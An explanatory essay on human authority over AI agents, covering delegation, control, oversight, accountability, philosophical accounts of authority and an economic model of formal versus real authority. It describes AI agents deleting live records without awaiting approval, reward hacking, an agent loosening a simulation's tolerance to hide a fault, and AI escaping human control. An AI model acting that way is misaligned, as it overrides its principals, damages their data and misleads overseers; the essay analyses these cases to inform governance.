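# Human authority over AI systems: delegation, control and the causes of AI incidents

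## What human authority over an AI system means

Human authority over an AI system is the recognised right of a person or organisation to decide what the system does. The subject draws on law, philosophy, management and safety engineering. It became a practical matter once companies began to let AI systems send messages, run programs, change files and spend money as well as answer questions. People who delegate such work usually expect to stay in charge of it. Researchers disagree about what being in charge means, and about whether accidents happen because people are no longer in charge or because the systems are faulty.

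In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler of building supplies uses an AI agent to maintain a database of 40,000 customer records. The firm's written policy gives an operations manager the final decision on deletions. The agent must list the records it proposes to delete and wait for her approval, and she can pause it at any time from a dashboard. When she tells it to clear out the duplicates, it misclassifies 3,000 live accounts as duplicates and deletes them without waiting. It can do so because the login that the IT department set up for it allows deletions without approval. The manager, who is watching eleven other automated jobs, finds out when a salesman calls about his missing customers. Similar deletions have happened in practice, including one by a coding agent from the company Replit (Fortune, 2025).

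The manager had the right to decide whether to delete those records. Unless her instruction about duplicates counts as a decision, neither she nor anyone else at the firm made one; the agent selected the deletion and carried it out. Several people could have stopped it. The manager could have paused the deletion if she had been watching, and weeks earlier an IT engineer could have issued a login without deletion rights. It is less clear who must answer for the deletion. The customers will hold the firm responsible, the firm may hold the agent's vendor responsible, and the manager and the engineer each have a reason to blame the other.

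Discussions of "human control" tend to conflate these matters. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared online communities that formed around AI agents and found that they all used the phrase but meant different things by it. Communities concerned with deployment used it to mean restricting what agents do, while more social communities used it to mean legitimacy, identity and accountability.

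### Who acts for whom, and with what right

The wholesaler is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts. The word comes from the law of agency. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American statement of that law, under which a human agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf "and subject to the principal's control". An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. It can act on a firm's behalf without being subject to the firm's control at all, so somebody has to check whether that control exists.

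*Delegation* means giving another person or system permission to decide or act within some scope on one's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sets a higher standard that also includes clear roles and boundaries, an assignment of responsibility, and accountability for the outcome. The broader definition fits the database better, since the wholesaler did delegate the work, even if it drew the boundaries carelessly. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) distinguishes delegation from activation. Someone who presses a factory's start button sets a machine going, whereas delegation typically hands over a specific function and involves some acceptance by the recipient. The wholesaler's agent fits neither description neatly, because it received a function and a good deal of discretion but did not accept the work as an employee accepts a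 post.

The scope of a delegation rarely matches what the delegate is able to do. Kolt takes this point from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that delegated power can serve more purposes than the delegate is allowed to use it for. The agent's login let it delete anything in the database, but it had permission to delete only duplicates, and only after approval. The instruction was also vague, because "clear out" could mean merge, archive or delete. The law expects a human agent to interpret the principal's wishes reasonably and, in some circumstances, to ask. Kolt expects AI agents to need similar rules of interpretation, because no principal can spell out every contingency in advance.

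*Authority* is a recognised right to decide a matter, so that others treat the decision as settling what happens. Philosophers have mostly studied the authority of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes authority from power, and morally legitimate authority from authority in a descriptive sense. The descriptive sense is enough for a deletion policy at a wholesaler, where the staff treat the manager's yes or no as final. But while colleagues can recognise her right to decide, an AI agent's compliance depends on training that makes it follow instructions and on software that blocks it when it does not. At the wholesaler, everybody recognised the manager's right, but nothing made the agent act on her decision. She had formal authority, the written right to decide, whether or not she had real authority, the effective say.

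*Influence* is any effect on what someone else decides, with or without a right to decide. Suppose the agent had waited and shown the manager a list headed "3,000 duplicates", and she had approved it without reading it. The decision would have been hers, but the agent's list would have been a major cause of it. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes recommending an action from executing it. It adds that a system may have technical access beyond its authorisation, as the wholesaler's agent did.

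### Watching, stopping and answering

*Control* is the ability to make a system's conduct follow one's decisions, including stopping or correcting it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which centres on the ability to "adjust or halt" an AI system's behaviour. Other fields use the word differently. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a military definition in which control is the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. In that sense, the manager controlled the agent all afternoon. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of how advanced AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure, warns that nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during an incident, which makes sense only if authority and control are different things.

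Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so the thing under control need not be the AI. If the wholesaler copied its database every night to a server the agent could not reach, the firm lost control of the agent on Thursday but kept control of its customer records, apart from a day's changes. This is why Chin and colleagues insist on asking who is in control and at what level. Their definition is too broad for judging whether a particular agent obeys a particular person, but it helps readers avoid treating every disobedient agent as a disaster.

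*Oversight* is watching and reviewing a system's conduct, with or without the power to change it at the time. Many authors include that power in their definition. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes meaningful human oversight to require real-time monitoring and, where necessary, overriding the agent's actions, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes intervention among the purposes of oversight. The weaker sense is more useful for studying accidents, because it covers a manager who could see what the system was doing but couldn't stop it. Oversight also doesn't have to mean approving each step. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), long chains of agent actions make that impossible, and people should instead decide at set points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Tomašev and colleagues list deleting a database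 among the irreversible tasks that call for stricter limits.

Accountability for the result is a separate matter. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) holds that delegating to a machine remains the person's own act, though it is hard to say who should account for a persistent problem when responsibility is spread over many people. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) adds that the prospect of consequences influences a person before she acts, which is not true of an AI agent. A clerk who thinks of deleting doubtful records knows that it may lose her the job, and this affects what she does. The agent has no job to lose. Its operators can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but consequences in the ordinary sense fall on the people around it.

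### Defects and governance conditions

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for actual harm and proposes "hazard" for events that are only potentially harmful. If the manager had pressed pause a second before the first record went, the event would have been a hazard in the OECD's terms. People can learn almost as much about the causes of such events from a near miss as from actual harm, which is a reason to use one word for both.

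A *technical defect* is a fault in the AI system itself, in its code, data or training. The agent's matching rule might have a bug that treats any two customers at one address as the same customer. Or its training might have rewarded a low count of duplicates, so that it learned to delete doubtful records to lower the count. Tomašev and colleagues call an imperfect or incomplete objective like this "reward misspecification", and the exploitation of its loopholes "reward hacking". *SoK* describes a related fault, "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system behaves correctly under training conditions but pursues a different effective goal when conditions change.

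A *governance condition* is an arrangement people make that control depends on, such as permissions, staffing, review, incentives or stop procedures. At the wholesaler, the overly broad login and the manager's load of twelve jobs at once were both governance conditions. The login and the agent's tendency to delete can both be *contributing factors*, which are conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe.

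The learned tendency to delete counts as a technical defect, even though people chose the training. If a human choice in a fault's history were enough to make it a failure of governance, every fault would be one, and no evidence could bear on what causes incidents. A rough test is to imagine another firm installing the same model. The tendency to delete would come with the model, but the login and the manager's workload would stay at the wholesaler. The test is less clear for the wholesaler's standing instructions to the agent, which would also stay behind but shape its conduct almost as directly as training does.

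### What causes incidents: the dispute

The deletion required a login that permitted it and an agent that chose it. On one view the login matters more, because incidents happen when people grant power without keeping the means to govern it. This is a structural explanation, one that looks to how the parts are arranged and not to the properties of any one part. DeBardeleben defends it, arguing that calling a model "rogue" misplaces accountability. An agent may be pursuing its assigned task the whole time, and the explanation has to show how that task came to carry power over things outside it. He grants that alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, is essential. But he argues that even a well-aligned model is not an accountable one, so the surrounding institution has to supply approval, review and the means of undoing mistakes.

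One objection is that none of this is new. Courts and regulators hold the firms that build and use an autopilot responsible, rather than the autopilot itself, and they could do the same with agents. DeBardeleben accepts most of this, but replies that liability has to turn into preventive controls before the agent acts, since otherwise it "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact". This is a good argument about who should take precautions, but it does not establish that the harm usually comes from missing precautions.

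Others think incidents happen because the systems behave wrongly, and that better arrangements only limit the damage. An old maintenance script could have held the same login for years without deleting a live account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting company Railway's account of a real deletion, Abdelwahab similarly notes that the company's interface honoured the agent's request just as it would have honoured one from a routine automated job. Nobody had told the agent to delete the database. Abdelwahab also blames an access token with far more reach than the work needed, so his account partly supports both sides. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers the far more extreme case in which AI systems escape everyone's control. It says the systems themselves would need sufficient capabilities and a harmful propensity to use them, and reports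 that experts disagree about how likely this outcome is. Doubts about safeguards also support placing the cause in the systems. *Regulating AI Agents* cautions that emergency stops and rollbacks might not be effective against agents. A firm that relies on these safeguards has to catch every mistake, whereas a model without the harmful tendency would be safer even when used carelessly.

A third group thinks the question is badly posed. Sienicki and Sienicki, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treat control as a property of the whole arrangement of software, people and institutions, and note that harm can arise from interactions among components that each work as designed. A crude matching rule does no damage if a person checks the list before anything is deleted, and a permissive login does none if the script using it is cautious. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question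 About Why* (Huang, 2026) objects for a different reason, arguing that investigators should ask at what level the authorisation applied rather than who handed over too much authority. Users authorise tasks and software checks single operations, but the harm appears in the outcome. The manager authorised a clear-out and the login permitted each deletion, but no one authorised the loss of 3,000 accounts.

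This last position is right that an incident seldom has a single cause, but the causes can still be compared. One can ask how much harm would remain if the firm kept the agent and repaired the login, the approvals and the staffing, and how much would remain if it only replaced the model with a better-behaved one. People who blame governance expect the repairs to prevent most of the harm whichever model is running. Those who blame the AI systems expect that, after the repairs, the same bad tendency would still cause harm in other ways, though with smaller losses.

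Each kind of evidence covers part of that comparison. Conceptual argument can show that two claims are compatible, or that one is true only by definition, but it cannot establish how often anything happens. An investigation of a single case can reconstruct the order of events and identify the missing safeguard, but investigators mostly study cases that went badly, and almost any bad outcome involves some missing safeguard.

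Incident databases provide counts, but their entries already include causal judgements. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), for instance, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision", which someone who blames governance would dispute. Experiments can change the model while holding working conditions fixed, or the reverse, so they come closest to comparing the effects of the two directly. However, their tasks are artificial and their participants have little to lose. Workplace records show whether the people with the right to intervene had the time, information and standing to do so. They also cover the days when nothing went wrong.

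## How influence differs from authority

A clerk at the wholesaler might keep a doubtful customer record because a colleague convinced him that the customer will order again, or because the operations manager told him to. Both people influence what he does, but only the manager uses authority. The colleague changes his mind about the customer, whereas he may follow the manager while still thinking the record is useless, because the decision belongs to her.

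### Raz's account of authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He calls his answer the service conception, because it holds that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. On this view, directives should rest on reasons that already apply to those people. A directive then replaces their own weighing of those reasons, so they should not treat it as one more reason to weigh. Under the normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate over someone to the extent that she is more likely to do what she has reason to do by following its directives than by following her own judgement.

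Raz's standard example is an arbitrator. Two people who cannot settle a dispute ask a third to weigh the reasons on each side and rule. If the two then weighed those reasons again, with the ruling as one more reason, they would defeat the purpose of asking. They would also count the same reasons twice, because the ruling already reflects them. The clerk is in a similar position if the manager considered the storage costs and the chance of new orders before telling him to keep the record.

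The test applies to each subject separately. The manager may know better than the clerk which customers will return but know less than the IT engineer about restoring a backup, so she could pass the test on the first subject and fail it on the second. Raz adds the condition that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. For example, a program that chose spouses better than most people do would still not have authority over whom they marry, because that choice should be their own.

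Robert Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, denied that authority can be justified, because he thought it incompatible with moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) compares Raz's account with this claim. An autonomous person decides for herself what is right, and someone who acts because of an order seems to have stopped doing that. The natural reply on Raz's behalf is that she can decide for herself that following someone else works better, as a patient does when she takes the dose her doctor prescribes. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's normal justification thesis does not capture what makes democratic authority legitimate. Many people think a law binds them because they had a fair share in making it, even if an expert would have given them better instructions.

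The thesis also seems to imply that too many people and systems have authority. A good tax adviser meets its condition for most of her clients, but she has no right to order them to do anything. An AI agent that recognises duplicate records better than the manager does also meets the condition. Its accuracy gives the manager a good reason to rely on its list, and perhaps to stop second-guessing it, but does not give the agent a right to delete the records. High accuracy therefore cannot establish that a system has authority, though it may help justify a person's decision to grant it some.

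### Advice, persuasion and agenda control

Advice gives someone another reason to consider and leaves her to weigh it. Persuasion changes what she believes or wants, so she weighs her options differently. Agenda control, a third kind of influence, determines which options she gets to consider. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued for studying it in 1962. Their colleagues had mostly measured power by who won recorded decisions, and they objected that a group can also use power to keep an issue from reaching a decision. In 1974 Steven Lukes went further and argued that power can shape people's wants so thoroughly that they have no complaint. The wholesaler's agent could influence the manager in each of these ways. It could give her a strong argument for deletion, leave archiving off the list of options, or describe old accounts as clutter in so many reports that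 she came to see them that way.

Agenda control can determine a result even when nobody hides an option. Suppose three directors vote on whether to keep, archive or delete old records. Ann's order of preference is keep, archive, delete. Ben's is archive, delete, keep, and Carla's is delete, keep, archive. Two of the three prefer keeping to archiving, two prefer archiving to deleting, and two prefer deleting to keeping. If they vote first between keeping and archiving, keeping wins and then loses to deleting. If they start with archiving against deleting, archiving wins and then loses to keeping. If they start with deleting against keeping, deleting wins and then loses to archiving. Whoever arranges the votes can therefore obtain any of the three results without casting a vote, provided the directors choose the option they prefer in each round and don't plan ahead.

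AI systems can also shape a choice by defining its terms. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when a system turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. A caseworker who then chooses freely among the highest-scoring applicants has still accepted the system's measure of need. This is a serious form of influence, but to call it authority, one has to say who treats the score as final. Ji's argument is stronger for institutions that require staff to follow a score than for those that only display it.

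### How the right to decide can lose its value

Economists have modelled how a person can keep formal authority, the right to decide, while someone else has real authority. Aghion and Tirole (1997) observe in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them.

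Their model has a principal and an agent, both of them people, who choose at most one project from several that look alike at the start. Each can investigate the projects and learns either everything about them or nothing. The principal learns everything with probability E and the agent with probability e. Some projects are so bad that neither person would choose one without information. The principal's best project is worth B to her. The agent has his own favourite, perhaps because it is easier or helps his career, and on average it is worth αB to her. In the simplest case, only two projects are worth considering, and one is worth B to her and the other nothing. Then α is the probability that the agent's favourite is also hers.

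Suppose the principal keeps the formal right. If she is informed, she chooses her best project and gains B. If she is not, she depends on the agent, who is informed with probability e and proposes his favourite. She accepts it, since αB is better than nothing. The agent's proposal therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e, and her expected gain, before the cost of investigating, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

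Now suppose she gives the right away. An informed agent takes his favourite project whatever she knows. Only when he is uninformed does he turn to her, and if she is informed he adopts her proposal. Her expected gain becomes

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

The difference between the two, Ee(1 − α)B, is what the right is worth to her. The right matters only when she knows enough to overrule the agent, he has found something to propose, and his proposal is not the one she wants.

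A busy manager might be informed about a fifth of her decisions (E = 0.2) and have an agent with e = 0.9 and α = 0.6. If she keeps the right to decide, she follows the agent's proposal in 72% of cases and her own information in 20%. In the remaining 8%, neither of them is informed and nothing happens. She gains 0.632B this way, compared with 0.56B if she gives the right to the agent. The following table varies E while holding e and α fixed.

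| Probability that the principal is informed (E) | Cases the agent's proposal decides | Gain if she keeps the right | Gain if she gives it away | Value of the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18% | 0.908B | 0.620B | 0.288B |
| 0.2 | 72% | 0.632B | 0.560B | 0.072B |
| 0.05 | 85.5% | 0.563B | 0.545B | 0.018B |
| 0 | 90% | 0.540B | 0.540B | 0 |

In the bottom row, the rules still let her refuse anything, but the right to decide is worth nothing to her. Aghion and Tirole mention overload and urgency among the causes of this loss. A superior who oversees too many activities has little time to learn about each one, so she approves many projects that do not suit her.

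The result is limited by its assumption that an uninformed principal prefers any sensible proposal to doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the plausible projects would cause her a loss, she can use her right to demand information before she approves. This works only if the agent can supply evidence she can verify. The wholesaler's manager, for example, could refuse any deletion list that did not show the date of each customer's last order. Her formal right would then still protect the live accounts without her having to find the duplicates herself.

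So far the probabilities have stayed fixed, but people investigate more or less depending on what they expect to gain. An agent whose superior may overrule him has less reason to investigate. In the model, his effort rises and hers falls when she gives him the right to decide, which can make delegation worthwhile. Suppose e is only 0.5 while she keeps the right, with E = 0.2 and α = 0.6 as before, so that she gains 0.44B. If delegation raised e to 0.8 and lowered E to 0.1, she would gain 0.50B and save some effort as well. In the busy manager's case, e is already 0.9, and if she delegated, even a perfectly informed agent could bring her only 0.6B. She would have to save more than 0.032B in effort for delegation to be worthwhile.

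The argument from initiative applies poorly to AI agents. An employee may lose interest if his boss keeps overruling him, but how thoroughly an AI agent searches depends mainly on its training, its instructions and the computing power available to it. The principal's side of the model applies much better. The gain from a small increase in E is (1 − αe)B, which is 0.46B for the busy manager. If she replaced her agent with a system for which e = 0.99 and α = 0.95, the gain would fall to about 0.06B. A sensible manager would check such a system far less, even if she had no automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. She would probably also be better off, at least until the system made a mistake that did much more damage than the average the model uses.

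*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which a strategist can get a decision carried out through control or influence. In this model, an AI strategist needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest. Gans assumes that AI excels where data are plentiful and has less credibility where judgement matters more, so his model explains why influence might replace authority but does not measure how often it does.

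### When an AI system's influence becomes authority

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to commercial AI advisers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park adds that the vendor holds some of this authority, because its training limits which recommendations the system will give. He models this limit as a cap on how far a system can move from its usual answer. A system that picks one option in 90% of neutral trials must shift by at least 0.51 nats, a unit of statistical distance, before it can favour the other. At 99%, the minimum rises to 1.61. In his tests on business scenarios, an open model was much less able to change its recommendation after alignment training, even when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. Park has only indirect evidence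 for closed commercial models, because outsiders cannot compare versions from before and after training. If he is right, a manager who rewrites her instructions may still receive the vendor's preferred answer.

The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a broader account in *Automatic Authorities* (2024). He uses the title term for computational systems "used to exercise power over us" by largely determining what people may know, what they may have and what options they face. He means the kind of power one person has over another. For example, if Alice wants Bob's company secrets, she can threaten to break his arm, which removes his option of staying silent unharmed. She can also show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, which changes his beliefs and perhaps his desires. Lazar measures such power by how strongly it affects someone, how much of their life it covers and how many people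 are subject to it. Even a slight push to each voter in an evenly divided country might decide an election.

Lazar then asks when the system itself has power, rather than the people who deploy it. A program that applies fixed rules may be only their tool. His rough test is whether the system can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise, and is outside the effective control of any other agent. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that have power. That judgement is open to question, because the companies that make these chatbots choose much of what the chatbots refuse to do and can change it.

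Even where the test succeeds, it establishes power but not the right to use it. An image generator that refuses to draw a celebrity removes an option, but that doesn't mean it was entitled to. Lazar (2022) himself separates the two in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, arguing that new power over people must meet standards of procedural legitimacy and proper authority. Where that power amounts to governing, which means settling, implementing and enforcing an institution's norms, reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to tell that it meets those standards. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that informs American decisions about bail. The head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness over another. Nobody gave him the right to influence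 all those judges, who keep the right to decide each case.

In his account of "authority without authorship", Kahl proposes that such influence turns into authority when four conditions converge: people have delegated discretion to the system, it persists over time, it has become embedded in infrastructure that others depend on, and the people it affects cannot exit. Kahl argues that such a system structures what people do and how they justify it, as authorities do, even though it did not write the standards it applies.

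The conditions separate some cases well. A navigation app has discretion and persists, but a driver can ignore it. An eligibility system for housing benefit might use similar technology, but an applicant who needs the money has nowhere else to apply. At the wholesaler, the answer depends on whose ability to leave is considered. The manager can pause the agent and customers can buy their cement elsewhere, but a junior clerk who gets his daily tasks from the agent cannot easily escape it without leaving his job. All four conditions come in degrees, so someone still has to judge how much of each is enough. They also identify inescapable power better than authority. A monopoly can have discretion over people who cannot leave, even if none of them regard its decisions as rightful.

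The research organisation RAND has tried to measure shifts in who has a say in collective decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement settles a choice whatever the others want. It is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

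A committee of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of those ten groups consists entirely of people, so the three remaining humans must be unanimous to win without an AI vote. Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement, and they call the loss human disenfranchisement if the two seats are simply removed. In that case, any two of the three remaining people could decide.

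Their third route, agenda control, is the hardest to see in such counts. If all five people keep their seats while an AI system chooses the two proposals they vote on, the final vote still has ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. An analyst who counted only the coalitions in that vote would find no change. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three routes because people do not know about the options the system has excluded. An audit would therefore have to examine how proposals reach the committee as well as how its members vote.

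Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, but Aghion and Tirole's model shows why that rate is hard to interpret. In the case with two relevant projects, the principal overrules the agent with probability Ee(1 − α), which is 7.2% for the busy manager. If she stops paying attention and E falls to 0.05, the rate drops to 1.8%. It also drops to 1.8% if her attention stays the same and the agent's proposals improve until α = 0.9. A falling override rate could therefore mean that she has lost real authority or that the agent's proposals have improved. One way to tell these apart is to insert proposals known to be bad and count how many she catches.

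In the formal end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This does not by itself imply rule by AI, because a company whose founder decides everything also fits the description. Boudreaux thinks people could not recover from such a state because AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems might cost too much. These risks are plausible and connect the model to the wider worry about gradual disempowerment, but the model's coalition counts do not establish them.

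### Whether an AI system can hold authority at all

Many philosophers would say that all these accounts misuse the word "authority". Himma (2024) holds in *The Nature of Authority* that authoritative instructions come only from personal and rationally competent beings. A manager who gives an order claims a right to give it, and her colleagues can demand that she justify the order or discipline her for abusing that right. The AI agent claims no such right and owes nobody a justification. On this view, staff who treat its list as final either misunderstand what the agent is or are obeying the people who told them to follow the list.

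Kahl replies that a system needs no intention, consciousness or authorship to exercise authority over other people's circumstances, and that people should be held responsible for how they design and maintain the delegation. Lazar similarly thinks that power requires much less than moral agency does. These replies succeed for real authority. Aghion and Tirole's agent decides 72% of cases without holding any formal right, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether he could claim one. The replies are less convincing against Himma, who writes about instructions that give people reasons to comply. A system can determine what happens to a benefits applicant without giving her any reason to accept it.

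Shariff's reply in *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) concedes more. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Shariff separates the formal right to issue a command from the probability that people will obey it, and argues that AI agents shift the main source of leverage to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. The framework is an untested proposal for comparing a company's documented authority with its actual practice, but its central suggestion is useful because it directs attention to people who can change the arrangement. At the wholesaler, they would include the IT engineer who issued the login, whom the deletion policy doesn't mention.

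Yet people can control an agent's objectives and permissions without deciding each case. Neither the engineer nor the vendor selected the 3,000 accounts, so the agent effectively made that decision. A firm that tells its customers "the AI decided" may be right about who had real authority, but this does not show that anyone gave the AI a right to decide, or that the firm is no longer accountable for the result.

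## How delegation differs from control, and what control requires

Delegation is a single act of permission, while control is an ability that lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. The wholesaler's manager delegated the clean-up of the customer database when she told the agent to clear out the duplicates. Whether she controlled the agent for the rest of the afternoon depended on such things as whether she was watching and whether the pause button worked. The following table shows how someone at the wholesaler could delegate without having control, or have control without having delegated.

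| | Control | No control |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The manager asks the agent to propose deletions, and the database accepts none without her approval. | The manager tells the agent to wait for approval, but its login lets it delete without any. |
| No delegation | An IT engineer can redirect or suspend the sales department's agent, which does no work for him. | A competitor's agent collects prices from the wholesaler's public website. |

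Delegation without control can also occur at the top of an organisation. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) describes a hypothetical chief executive who sets a strategy that an AI system carries out through thousands of small decisions nobody reviews, and concludes that the executive's authority becomes nominal. That does not follow from the lack of review alone, because chief executives have never reviewed most of their employees' small decisions either. An executive keeps control of a large organisation if she can find out when those decisions add up to something she would not have chosen, and can then change them.

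Withdrawing a permission does not restore control. Suppose the manager tells the agent that it may no longer delete anything. The delegation has ended, but the agent's login still allows deletions until the IT department changes it. Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that delegation is legitimate only if users can suspend, change or revoke it. Doing so is harder when the agent has passed part of the job to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the access a sub-task needs, and that software should cancel access all the way down the chain when one agent behaves suspiciously. Otherwise the manager could suspend one agent while another she doesn't know about keeps deleting records.

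### Why being in the loop is not enough

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, but had no detailed theory of what that control would consist of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a person can be present, and even able to affect a machine, without controlling what matters. She may influence only a minor part of the process, know so little that her job amounts to pressing a button when a light comes on, or misunderstand what the machine can do.

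Their theory adapts the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person controls an action if it comes from her own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons, even if her behaviour has ordinary causes. So people can hand a decision to a machine and still keep control, provided the machine's conduct depends on human reasons in the right way.

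Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state two necessary conditions for control. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes their further requirement that this person have "a proper moral understanding" of what the system does.

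*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as whether a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. Engineers usually use "control" to mean something different, the causal link between a controller and a machine, for example whether a command arrives and how fast. The wholesaler's staff could test for tracking by copying the database, adding a fresh order to a doubtful account and running the agent again. If the agent tracked the manager's reasons, it would now keep that account.

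Tracing is harder to judge. The IT engineer knew what the login allowed and the manager knew about the clear-out, but neither knew both. If tracing requires one person who understood the whole danger, the wholesaler failed the condition, even though its records would show who issued the login and who gave the instruction.

The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons count. The manager wants a tidy database, the salesman wants to keep his contacts, and a customer may want the firm to keep her warranty records. An agent cannot track all of these when they conflict. A more serious problem is that the condition comes close to treating good behaviour as control. An agent that always did what the manager wanted would satisfy it even if nobody could stop the agent, and she would discover this only when it first misjudged what she wanted. Tracking is therefore best understood as one part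 of control, which also requires the ability to intervene.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) notes that involving a person guarantees little if the system works far faster and at a far larger scale than she can. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, respond to this problem by separating control from oversight. For them, control is operational, happens before or during a system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or consists of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them or give people incentives to avoid future ones. At the wholesaler, a database that refuses unapproved deletions would be a form of control, and a monthly audit of deletions would be oversight. The audit could lead to better controls, but it could not prevent deletions that had already happened.

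Manheim and Homewood argue that control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge what is acceptable as it happens. Engineers can define the limits of a car's fuel injector, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. A bank protects its customers differently, since it can often reverse a fraudulent payment afterwards. AI systems that change complex software are much harder to supervise in real time, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will affect. Manheim and Homewood suggest automated tests or formal proofs for that work, but accept that for some systems no existing method is enough.

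Supervision can also stop working when the use of a system changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on an adult passenger to take over in heavy rain. If its operator begins using it to transport children, the supervision fails even though nothing in the car has broken. Manheim and Homewood therefore want firms to write down, for each risk, what their method of supervision assumes and how it could fail. Stating that there is a human in the loop would not be enough.

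### What people may delegate, and who answers for it

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than they do. The United States Congress, for example, gives agencies power over medicines, pollution and much else, and the agencies may drift from the purposes Congress intended. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares this to people delegating work to capable AI systems, and draws on the American law that governs agencies.

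Some of that law limits what Congress may hand over. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and it must be especially explicit on questions of major importance. By analogy, Caputo suggests that people might keep certain decisions for themselves, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military, or let AI systems make them only under close instruction. For less critical work, an AI system could research and propose a risk threshold, and an accountable person would decide whether to adopt it. The wholesaler's instruction to "clear out the duplicates" would be a poor intelligible principle. A much better one would be an instruction to propose for deletion any record that shares a tax number with another and shows no order in three years.

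Other rules help judges supervise experts whose work they cannot fully assess. A court may not know the right limit for a pollutant, but it can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification invented later. Caputo would require AI systems to give reasons too. The proposal depends on those reasons being the real ones, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it. Caputo argues, however, that research into the inner workings of AI models could eventually reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about a human official's. Until then, the analogy supports limiting what is delegated better than it supports relying on stated reasons. It also fits slow decisions better than fast ones, since an affected company can often challenge a regulation in court before it does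 much damage.

Unlike AI agents, human officials also have something to lose, a difference DeBardeleben calls *accountability asymmetry*. One of his examples is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen the numerical tolerance until the run finishes, which would hide the fault the scientists needed to see. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her career. The agent might foresee just as well that the fault would be hidden, but loosen the tolerance anyway if its objective rewarded finishing the run.

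The asymmetry matters less for honest mistakes. A clerk who believed that the 3,000 accounts were duplicates might have deleted them too, and fear of dismissal would have helped only by making him check more carefully.

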